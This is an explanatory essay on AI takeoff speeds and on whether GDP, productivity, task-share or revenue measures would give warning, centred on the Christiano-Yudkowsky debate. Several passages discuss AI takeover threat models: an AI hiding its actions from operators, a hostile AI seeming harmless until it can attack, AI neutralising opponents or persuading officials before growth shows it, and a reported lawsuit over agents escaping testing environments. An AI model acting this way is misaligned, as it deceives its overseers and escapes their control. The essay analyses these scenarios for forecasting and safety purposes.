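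Even an error this large has little effect on measured GDP growth if it affects only one product. Spread over 192 years, it comes to less than 4 per cent a year. If lighting had taken 1 per cent of spending throughout, the error would have lowered measured growth by less than 0.04 percentage points a year. Nordhaus was more worried that many other products had changed as much as lighting had.

New products cause a similar problem when they enter the price index late. Americans could buy mobile phones from 1983, but the consumer price index left them out until 1998, after much of the fall in their price. Free products are even harder to measure, because GDP is based on what people pay. If someone drafts a contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured legal services fall by $300, though the customer is better off. The accounts also leave out much of the work firms do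 to reorganise around a technology, and this omission causes the productivity J-curve.

These gaps make GDP a poor measure of how much better off people are, but they do not necessarily hide an acceleration in growth. Statisticians have always missed some improvements. If true growth had accelerated while measured growth stayed the same, they would have to be missing more than they used to.

### Computers and the statistics

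In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, roughly half its pace in the previous 25 years.

Arithmetic like Hulten's explains part of the puzzle. Most offices had computers, but these were still a small part of all the equipment and buildings that firms used. Suppose income from computers was 1 per cent of national income and firms' stock of them grew by 25 per cent a year. That would add a quarter of a percentage point to economic growth, which is less than growth usually varies from one year to the next.

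Productivity growth rose from about 1995, to nearly 3 per cent a year. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. But the faster growth lasted only about ten years. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, the rate was back at 1.5 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), while computers kept improving. Solow was right about 1987, but it would have been wrong to conclude that computers would never affect productivity.

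### When GDP does jump

Total output can change quickly when something affects most of the economy at once. US GDP grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, as the government turned much of industry over to war production and millions of people found work. GDP fell by about 8 per cent in three months in the spring of 2020, when covid closed shops, restaurants and schools.

A bad shock to one industry can also reduce GDP by much more than the industry's size suggests. In the table above, when products are complements, making the industry ten times as productive raises GDP by 0.9 per cent, but making it a tenth as productive lowers it by 8.3 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart, the supermarket chain, with electricity production. Each has sales of around 4 per cent of US GDP, so they matter equally under Hulten's formula. But if Walmart closed, shoppers could go to another supermarket,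 while most factories and offices would have to stop without power. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cut world output by 0.61 per cent, almost three times the 0.23 per cent that Hulten's formula gives.

Jones argues that the need for many complementary tasks slows down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one essential part can cause very large losses. His example is someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system. GDP could therefore reflect AI's benefits slowly and still fall abruptly after a disaster.

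A useful technology could produce a jump in GDP too, if enough industries adopted it together. A tool that makes workers 20 per cent more productive raises output by about 1 per cent if it is used in 5 per cent of the economy, and by about 12 per cent if it is used in 60 per cent. A 12 per cent rise within a year or two would be obvious in GDP figures. Industries have rarely moved together like this, because they have different adoption thresholds and lack different complementary inputs.

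### What if thinking were unlimited?

AI that could do all mental work would affect nearly every industry, but physical limits would remain. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI's economic effects, holds technology and the amount of machinery and buildings fixed while letting the supply of cognitive labour grow without limit. GDP in his model rises only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

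A simple calculation shows how such a ceiling can arise. If cognitive work earns half of all income and everything else earns the other half, an elasticity of substitution of two thirds gives

highest possible GDP ÷ GDP today = 1 ÷ (0.5)² = 4

With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be only 2, and with an elasticity of 1 there would be no ceiling. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of AI.

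Fourfold growth would still be enormous. By the historical estimates Davidson uses, world output took 42 years to grow that much, from 1977 to 2019. He also doesn't expect technology to stay fixed, because AI could invent better machines and help build more of them, and both would raise the ceiling.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that growth speeds up slowly even when technology improves. They fit a model with many complementary tasks to US data since 1950. If AI continues the earlier pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks in which human labour was limiting output. The exact dates deserve little weight, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms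 had automated each year by asking ChatGPT. The delay follows from the assumption that every task is essential. If firms could redesign their work to avoid the tasks AI does badly, growth could speed up sooner.

### The AI boom in the 2026 accounts

Spending on data centres and the equipment in them had reached about $840 billion a year by late 2026, or 2.5 per cent of US GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Yet Furman estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

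The main reason is imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the AI boom. Spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumed that three quarters of this went on imports. The total effect was about 0.6 per cent, including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose. He stresses that this is one model, and the estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

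Interest rates also smooth total GDP. When the economy is near full employment, extra demand raises them, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. In the first estimates for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, while housing investment shrank at 3.3 per cent (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

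The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 per cent. The growth estimate was revised up from 3.4 per cent, which Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes to consumer spending and investment in AI and software. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

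Productivity figures would be better evidence that AI is changing how people work:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but a single quarter is a poor guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 3.6 per cent, and growth over the whole year was only slightly above the long-run average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity so far appears small, and that the recent improvement probably comes from causes older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.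 Furman thinks a small gain from AI has begun to appear, but calls the signs debatable.

### Young workers

Carollo and colleagues also find small and mixed effects on employment, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. Findings about that group conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in the total number employed. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young people in Canada were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI.

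Some of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Hiring can fall without employment falling immediately if fewer people leave their jobs. The Canadian result suggests that a general slowdown is partly responsible, since employers usually cut back on new recruits before they dismiss experienced staff. A slowdown could also produce a gap between occupations if it hit software and other industries exposed to AI hardest. To separate the effects of AI from those of a slowdown, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

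Even the largest of these estimates would barely change national totals. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 1 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would lower total employment by about 0.2 per cent, or less if some of them found other work.

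## What did Christiano and Yudkowsky each expect to be continuous?

Yudkowsky expects world GDP to stay near its usual trend until AI abruptly ends the human economy. Christiano expects AI to speed up growth for years before any system is powerful enough to do that. Both think AI will improve continuously in some respects, but they disagree about which ones, and so about how much warning people will get.

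### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) and a longer essay the same year, Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The weaker AI would have almost as large an effect, so AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

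The claim about effects needs more support than the claim about building, and Christiano bases it on developers' desire to make their systems useful. If some change would make an AI far more useful, he expects them to make it as early as they can, even if they have to spend more money or give up some speed. Investors have a similar motive. If a company can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that transformed the world but could not take it over, and made enormous profits for those six months.

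Christiano answers most arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that a less capable AI will come first. He expects an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before one that is great at it, and an AI that companies need somewhat longer to put to work before one they can use almost at once. He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

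### When AI overtakes people

Christiano expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow until it equals and then passes the human contribution. Suppose people contribute 100 units of progress a year, while AI contributes 12.5 at first and doubles its contribution every year.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
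| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

The total speeds up noticeably around year 3, although AI grows at the same rate throughout. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that GDP could behave like this total, hardly responding to AI until AI is close to overtaking everything else.

AI's own growth should also speed up once AI does most of the research. In Christiano's rough picture, AI's output doubles once a year while people drive progress, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the last one-year doubling would fit into a single year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but it would still take months to build up.

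In a September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole system, including its bottlenecks. He said that if a human gatekeeper kept research from ever doubling in speed, he would have been wrong.

### Three separate curves

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will come first, but thinks we can infer little from this about their effects. He distinguishes a system's technology from the ability it gives and the impact of that ability. A system with 95 per cent of the technology may have far less than 95 per cent of the ability, and less than 10 per cent of the impact. His examples included Amazon, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He thinks AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but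 broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

An AI's impact may also jump while its ability grows smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would probably catch it, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. Alexander gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year, so people would see no sign of hostility before it attacked.

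Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from having much effect. He imagines a company whose technology can already drive a car perfectly well, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have let the company sell the car.

Yudkowsky expects no warning in GDP figures, because one innovation rarely moves total output much, and an AI that could build its own machines would not depend on human suppliers or customers. He mainly expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of spectacular growth first.

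### Almost a chain reaction

The first nuclear reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky points out that the pile existed in almost the same form an hour before it first sustained a chain reaction. Researchers had also built smaller piles, but these had produced hardly any power.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. A single split then leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

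1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

| k | Total splits for each one started from outside |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| above 1 | no limit |

Yudkowsky raised the difference between 0.999 and 1.001 in answer to Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the process runs away, even though the two systems may have nearly the same design.

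Christiano can use the same numbers. Output rises a hundredfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.999, so people who wanted the output would have good reason to build, sell and improve piles that never reached 1. They could also predict the threshold. The reciprocal of the output is 1 − k, so if k rises steadily, the reciprocal falls in a straight line towards zero. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used a plot of this kind while adding layers to their pile to predict correctly about how many it would need.

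Fermi's team knew from theory which quantity to plot. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows the right quantity for AI. When Christiano proposed measuring how fast AI was progressing, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

Even above the threshold, growth can be slow at first. Suppose an outside source adds one neutron per generation. After 1,000 generations, a pile with a k of 0.999 has about 630 neutrons, and one with a k of 1.001 has about 1,700. After 10,000 generations, the first has about 1,000 and the second has about 22 million. Someone who saw only the early generations would find it hard to tell which pile was dangerous.

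### How long does AI stay near the threshold?

How much use people get from a nearly critical pile depends on how fast k is rising. The table shows the time between the pile passing each level of output and k reaching 1.

| Yearly rise in k | Output of 10 | Output of 100 | Output of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 year before | 5 weeks before | 4 days before |
| 0.01 | 10 years before | 1 year before | 5 weeks before |
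| 0.001 | 100 years before | 10 years before | 1 year before |

People have a decade to build an industry around an output of 100 in the bottom row, but only five weeks in the top row, and national accounts would show nothing in that time. Both rows use the same formula, and every quantity rises continuously.

A week after the first exchange, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed much the same question about what Yudkowsky calls a "foom", in which an AI improves itself until it is far beyond human ability. Christiano thought a two-hour foom was practically impossible, because an AI that could foom in two years would exist first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. If it came only a month earlier, the faster AI would still finish first.

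Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need for a foom might halve every year. It would then take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours. We can also work out which AI would finish first:

finishing date = starting date + time needed

Starting later means finishing earlier as long as the time needed falls by more than one day for each day of waiting. If the time needed halves every h years, waiting stops helping once it has fallen to h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44h, years. The AI that finishes first therefore takes about 17 months if the halving time is one year, and about ten days if it is one week.

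The argument that a slower AI must come first does not by itself rule out a very fast takeoff. Christiano's case also requires the halving time to stay near its current value as AI approaches the threshold. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects that the time needed will drop from infinity to something short, while Christiano expects that it will drop to something long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

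### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sharp threshold is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that people have, but they have never built a spaceship that could get even 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. Alexander compares the seven million years separating chimpanzees from people with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history would be about one year, though he calls the comparison very forced.

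Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for science, so a few changes that would make them much better at science could have gone untried, whereas AI developers would try such changes. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, its sales leap, but a company that cared about profit would have opened it years earlier.

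Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select people for building nuclear reactors either. People build them with brains that evolved for making stone tools and outwitting one another, so a small change in design must be able to produce abilities in many fields at once. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that AI developers, who test for usefulness at every stage, would find one before building anything else of great value.

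The two also disagree about what changed in the brain. Christiano thinks people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky asks why elephants or large dinosaurs did not then develop human-level intelligence first, since a bigger brain would have been a smaller burden relative to their size, and concludes that people have better mental algorithms. When Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would think if brain size turned out to be the main cause, he said it would be a "pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff, so evidence from biology might change his mind.

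### Does investment remove jumps?

Christiano distinguishes innovations from industries. A new invention starts small, and by the time it matters, many people are working on it and have already made the easy improvements. He therefore expects AI progress to get less jumpy as the field grows.

Go programs had improved steadily for decades, mostly through the work of individuals and small groups, before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then redid the calculation and got about ten. That would barely count as a moderate discontinuity, and it fits his view that jumps happen where little money has been spent before.

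Yudkowsky answers that a big field can have neglected areas. Governments spent huge sums on weapons before 1942, but almost none of it went on nuclear reactors. AI companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars while the decisive idea came from a small project that few people took seriously. Christiano notes that the United States, which built the atomic bomb, accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the US share. The case partly supports each side, because the bomb was a small part of the military budget but not an obscure side project.

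Hundreds of billions of dollars a year now go into data centres, so AI is an industry in Christiano's sense. He said in 2021 that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in total to a trillion in a single year, and the build-up has been slower than that. But most of this money goes on similar kinds of model. It makes a surprise from that kind of model less likely, but we can infer little from it about a very different kind.

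### Do rules block the partial benefits?

If regulators stop people from using imperfect AI, its benefits could stay small until an AI appears that can ignore regulators. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly medicine, housing and cars. He compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to a car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations but is almost worthless economically.

Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. Factories, solar panels, chips and data centres mostly face fewer such rules, and Google was already using AI to manage its own computers. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that if AI helped the world quadruple its production of computing power, he would start to see that as part of a foom, even if world GDP rose by only 10 per cent.

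Driverless taxis have since reached the public, so rules only delayed this benefit. Drug trials, though, still take years. Christiano also allows for one way barriers could cause a sudden takeoff. If people refused to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds, years of unused ability would take effect at once.

### Which past cases count?

Alexander calls much of the debate "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. Christiano prefers comparisons to computers, ships and chess programs, while Yudkowsky prefers atomic bombs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

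Rohin Shah went through a dozen inventions that someone had proposed as jumps. He accepted nuclear weapons and the printing press, and thought rockets and aluminium might count. He set others aside because the proposed jump was in the wrong measure. Petroleum use may have risen suddenly, for example, but the relevant measure is whether people could suddenly heat their homes much better. The type of transistor in nearly all modern chips was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Shah said he knew little about most of these fields, so his verdicts are less useful than his test, which was whether many people were already trying to improve the thing that jumped.

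Shah was willing to suppose that about a quarter of technologies make a big jump at some point. But a jump just as AI reaches human level is much more specific, and he gave it a less than 5 per cent chance before allowing for errors in his reasoning.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to starting from history at all. When the debate continued among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will produce a bomb able to destroy a city. That person could learn almost nothing from the sizes of earlier ships and buildings about whether the bomb could also destroy the Earth. Shah largely agreed about new physics, but saw nothing comparable in AI, and thought human-level AI might be no more special than the first bridge over ten metres long. They therefore disagreed about whether general intelligence differs in kind from what AI systems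 already do.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that more examples will settle such disputes. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suggests that people's intuitions about jumps come more from how they do mathematics than from particular facts, and that clever people can usually reinterpret a new fact to fit their intuitions. Christiano and Yudkowsky made little progress between 2018 and 2021 despite long discussions, which is some evidence for Kulveit's view, though a dispute about events that have not happened yet would be slow to settle anyway.

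Kulveit also distinguishes a very steep rise from a true jump, because people can stop partway up a steep rise. A commenter asked how this distinction would help if an AI went from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that developers could still halt training if they had set up good monitoring beforehand. Without it, the distinction would hardly matter in practice.

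### Coding assistants since 2021

In the summer of 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, and Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their views into a bet about it. Christiano thought Codex was an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. He expected a long series of slightly better assistants that would greatly speed up programming before AI became dangerous. His rough guess was that income would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double every year.

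Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered, half seriously, to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve, but they never agreed on terms.

On Christiano's curve, income would have been at most about $210 million a year by February 2026. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had by then passed $2.5 billion a year on its own, nine months after its release. That is about twelve times as much. Income would have had to double every six or seven months to reach that level from $10 million in 2021.

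Christiano was wrong about the speed but right about the order of events. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, went on sale in 2022, and Cursor's revenue grew from about $100 million a year to $1 billion a year during 2025. Claude Code therefore had predecessors that did much the same job and earned a sizeable fraction of what it earned, as his argument requires.

Yudkowsky would have won the bet as he worded it, but he had allowed for both stagnation and a leap, so almost any result would have fit his view. Christiano complained at the time that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises without predicting them. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that his theory is mainly about what happens near the end.

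The latest models have also surprised people who follow the field closely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says two of them performed significantly above the writer's expectations. *Q1 2026 timelines update* finds that METR's time horizons kept to their fast trend since 2024, while the use of coding agents grew explosively. Reliability thresholds would produce this combination, because an agent becomes much more valuable once it is reliable enough for a programmer to hand it a whole task. If so, Christiano was right to expect ability to improve continuously, and Yudkowsky was right that income need not follow the same curve.

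The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast the automation of coding from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It subtracts one from the speed-up factor and measures how fast the result doubles. If AI makes programmers 20 per cent faster, the result is 0.2, and after about 2.3 doublings they work twice as fast as they would without AI. This measure is close to the quantity Christiano wanted to follow in 2021, but it covers only programming, and an AI company that writes code twice as fast may not do its research twice as fast.

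## Which measure should a forecast of AI takeoff use?

Knowing how much faster AI companies will write code isn't enough to predict when hospitals, armies or national economies will change. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore separates capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in their effects on the world. He calls AI's economic impact significant once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, and transformative once it makes the economy grow roughly ten times as fast.

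A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. AI might become able to do every kind of mental work within three years, but its impact would be slow if regulators opened industries to it one at a time over forty years.

AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities if the delay in adopting AI shrinks as it improves. Suppose AI can do a fifth of mental work in 2030, but firms need ten years to adopt it. By 2036 AI can do all mental work, and firms need only five years to adopt it because the AI does most of the reorganising. Capabilities take six years to go from a fifth of mental work to all of it, but use takes only one year, from 2040 to 2041. In Davidson's extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy until a hostile system takes control by force.

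In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson thinks AI will probably go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. If AI does what people intend, he weakly expects actual use to take about ten years to go from 20 to over 95 per cent, because workers will resist, organisations will be slow, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. If both rises started together and use grew evenly, AI would be doing only about 42 per cent of tasks when it became able to do all of them.

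Davidson isn't confident about this, because AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release them all at once. The impact would then come later, but very quickly once it began.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, people would see several years of very unusual growth before the most extreme growth began.

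A simple model shows how the test can go wrong. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that

total output = human output + AI output

Human output stays at 1, and AI output grows by the same factor every year.

| Yearly growth in AI output | Total four years before the first one-year doubling | Total when that doubling begins | Growth over the four years | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
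| 2.5 times | 1.05 | 3.00 | 2.85 times | Yes |
| 3 times | 1.01 | 2.00 | 1.98 times | No, just short |
| 4 times | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 times | No |

When AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total had grown from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. When AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins earlier, at an AI output of 0.5, and the total grows by only about 50 per cent in the four years before it. AI output grows smoothly in every row, yet two of the three rows fail a test that many people use to distinguish gradual takeoffs from sudden ones.

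The result for tripling depends on keeping human output fixed. If human output grows by 3 per cent a year instead, total output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years and the world passes the test, but it still fails with quadrupling.

Christiano made a similar point about human growth in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, and thought AI's economic output was then growing more than threefold a year. But he expected other things to slow the takeoff. People and AI should produce more together than they would separately, so AI's effect on output would appear earlier. AI research also needs computers and experiments, and doubling the supply of labour doesn't double those. However, if AI works mostly on improving AI, its growth could speed up while it is still a tiny part of the economy.

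Christiano gave a 30 per cent chance that the world would fail the test when he proposed it. In the reply he raised this to 40 or 50 per cent, but nearly all of that was for worlds that would only narrowly fail. He gave less than 10 per cent to a takeoff with almost no warning. So a forecaster who moves from "slow" to "fast" on this test may have changed their mind very little about what will happen.

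Davidson's version avoids the sharp boundary by comparing each doubling time with the next. If successive doublings of output take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His best guess was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 per cent.

A fast takeoff would be historically very unusual by either version. All the ratios since 1913 in Davidson's figures are below 2. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another in the previous six thousand years, around the start of farming. Estimates of output for those periods are extremely rough, so the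 precedents show little more than that such a break is possible.

### What if control is lost before growth speeds up?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP is the wrong measure to watch. He thinks people who want to reduce the risk from AI should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce it. This could come years before growth in world output speeds up.

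Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from what AI can do, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. Suppose AI that could transform the economy takes six years to spread, because firms have to design products and build factories. Two years after it appears, someone builds AI that could win a political struggle, and winning takes only one year. The point of no return then comes three years before the growth, even though the AI that causes it was invented later.

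Cost could have the same effect. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the money as a political faction's secret adviser. Governments could also keep their best systems for themselves, so that little of the world's AI research reached the market. Kokotajlo thinks an AI might only have to persuade those in power that existing safeguards were good enough, rather than conquer anyone.

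Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. The 1700 date is debatable, because Europeans then ruled neither China nor most of India, where about half the world's people lived. But Britain conquered most of India before 1850, so conquest still came before faster growth even with a later date. A bigger problem is that epidemics did so much to defeat the peoples of the Americas, which makes those conquests weaker evidence about what better technology can achieve. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

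He would instead call a takeoff slower the more the following conditions hold in the period before the point of no return:

- AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from (warning shots).
- The important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risk.
- Many projects have advanced AI, rather than a few.
- The world is already in upheaval, with important things happening fast.

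Two of his scenarios show how this definition and the GDP test can disagree. In one, profitable but weaker AI has alarmed everyone, there have been plenty of warning shots, and many groups have advanced systems, so takeoff is slow by his definition. But new technology takes years to spread, so the point of no return passes while economic growth is still normal. Growth later jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, which makes takeoff fast by the GDP test.

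In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build a single human-level AI. Each hour of the AI's thinking costs $10,000, so it cannot change the economy much, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output comfortably passes Christiano's test, but only after people have lost control.

These scenarios show that the two definitions can disagree, but not how often they would. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first. He thought companies would develop and release AI products much faster than they had earlier products, so the AI products could affect growth in the months or years before a substantially better AI arrived. Coding agents are a good example of this speed, since Claude Code was earning billions within nine months, but a product can spread quickly and still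 be far too small to affect world output.

Kokotajlo's five conditions are closer than GDP to what people worried about AI care about, but they are harder to score. Two forecasters could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the world was in enough upheaval. Some parts can be counted, though. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. A forecaster could predict how many such incidents will occur by a certain date, but would also have to specify how serious an incident must be to count.

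### Why people still use GDP

GDP is a practical measure because governments publish it regularly, using broadly similar methods, and no AI company can keep it secret. Davidson also values it because it correlates with military power, technological progress and how much a civilisation can produce. He expects growth to stay steady without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, so if growth sped up sharply with no other obvious cause, AI would be the likely explanation.

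However, GDP correlates only loosely with military power. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly 0.25% of US output during the war, and a forecaster watching GDP would not have noticed it. GDP also smooths out changes in single industries. Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous abilities, so he relies mainly on measures of capability.

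GDP therefore seems a good measure for someone planning taxes or pensions, who needs to know when the whole economy will change. It gives poor warning to someone who wants to act before the point of no return, and several other measures should respond sooner.

| Measure | What it could detect early | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do | Abilities that firms have not yet put to use | Dangerous abilities that nobody pays for |
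| AI revenue | Growing demand, within months | Free use, secret systems and use inside AI companies |
| Speed-up of AI research | AI helping to build better AI before anyone sells it | Whether anything outside AI companies has changed |

### Counting tasks

Davidson calculates the share of cognitive tasks AI could do by weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. If 2 per cent of all pay for cognitive tasks went to writing reports, that task has a weight of 2 per cent. AI can "readily" do a task, and the task counts towards the share, only if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year.

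He also distinguishes being able to do a task from having enough computer chips to do it for everyone. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has fully automated email only when it could write more than a billion equally good ones a day. The distinction matters because a company might train a very capable system but have the chips to run only a few copies.

Nobody can yet measure this directly, and surveys mostly count what AI does rather than what it could do. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected, though assisting with a task is much less than doing it alone.

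A rising share of automated tasks may also be a weaker sign than it seems that the rest will soon be automated. Davidson points out that we may already have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in farming, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest. If AI does 20 per cent of today's tasks in a similarly narrow way, automating the other 80 per cent could take many decades.

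### Following the money

Revenue is much easier to measure than tasks, and it shows that somebody found the AI worth paying for. Christiano thought the biggest question for his GDP test was probably how much revenue AI would earn before transformative AI. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued investments in AI.

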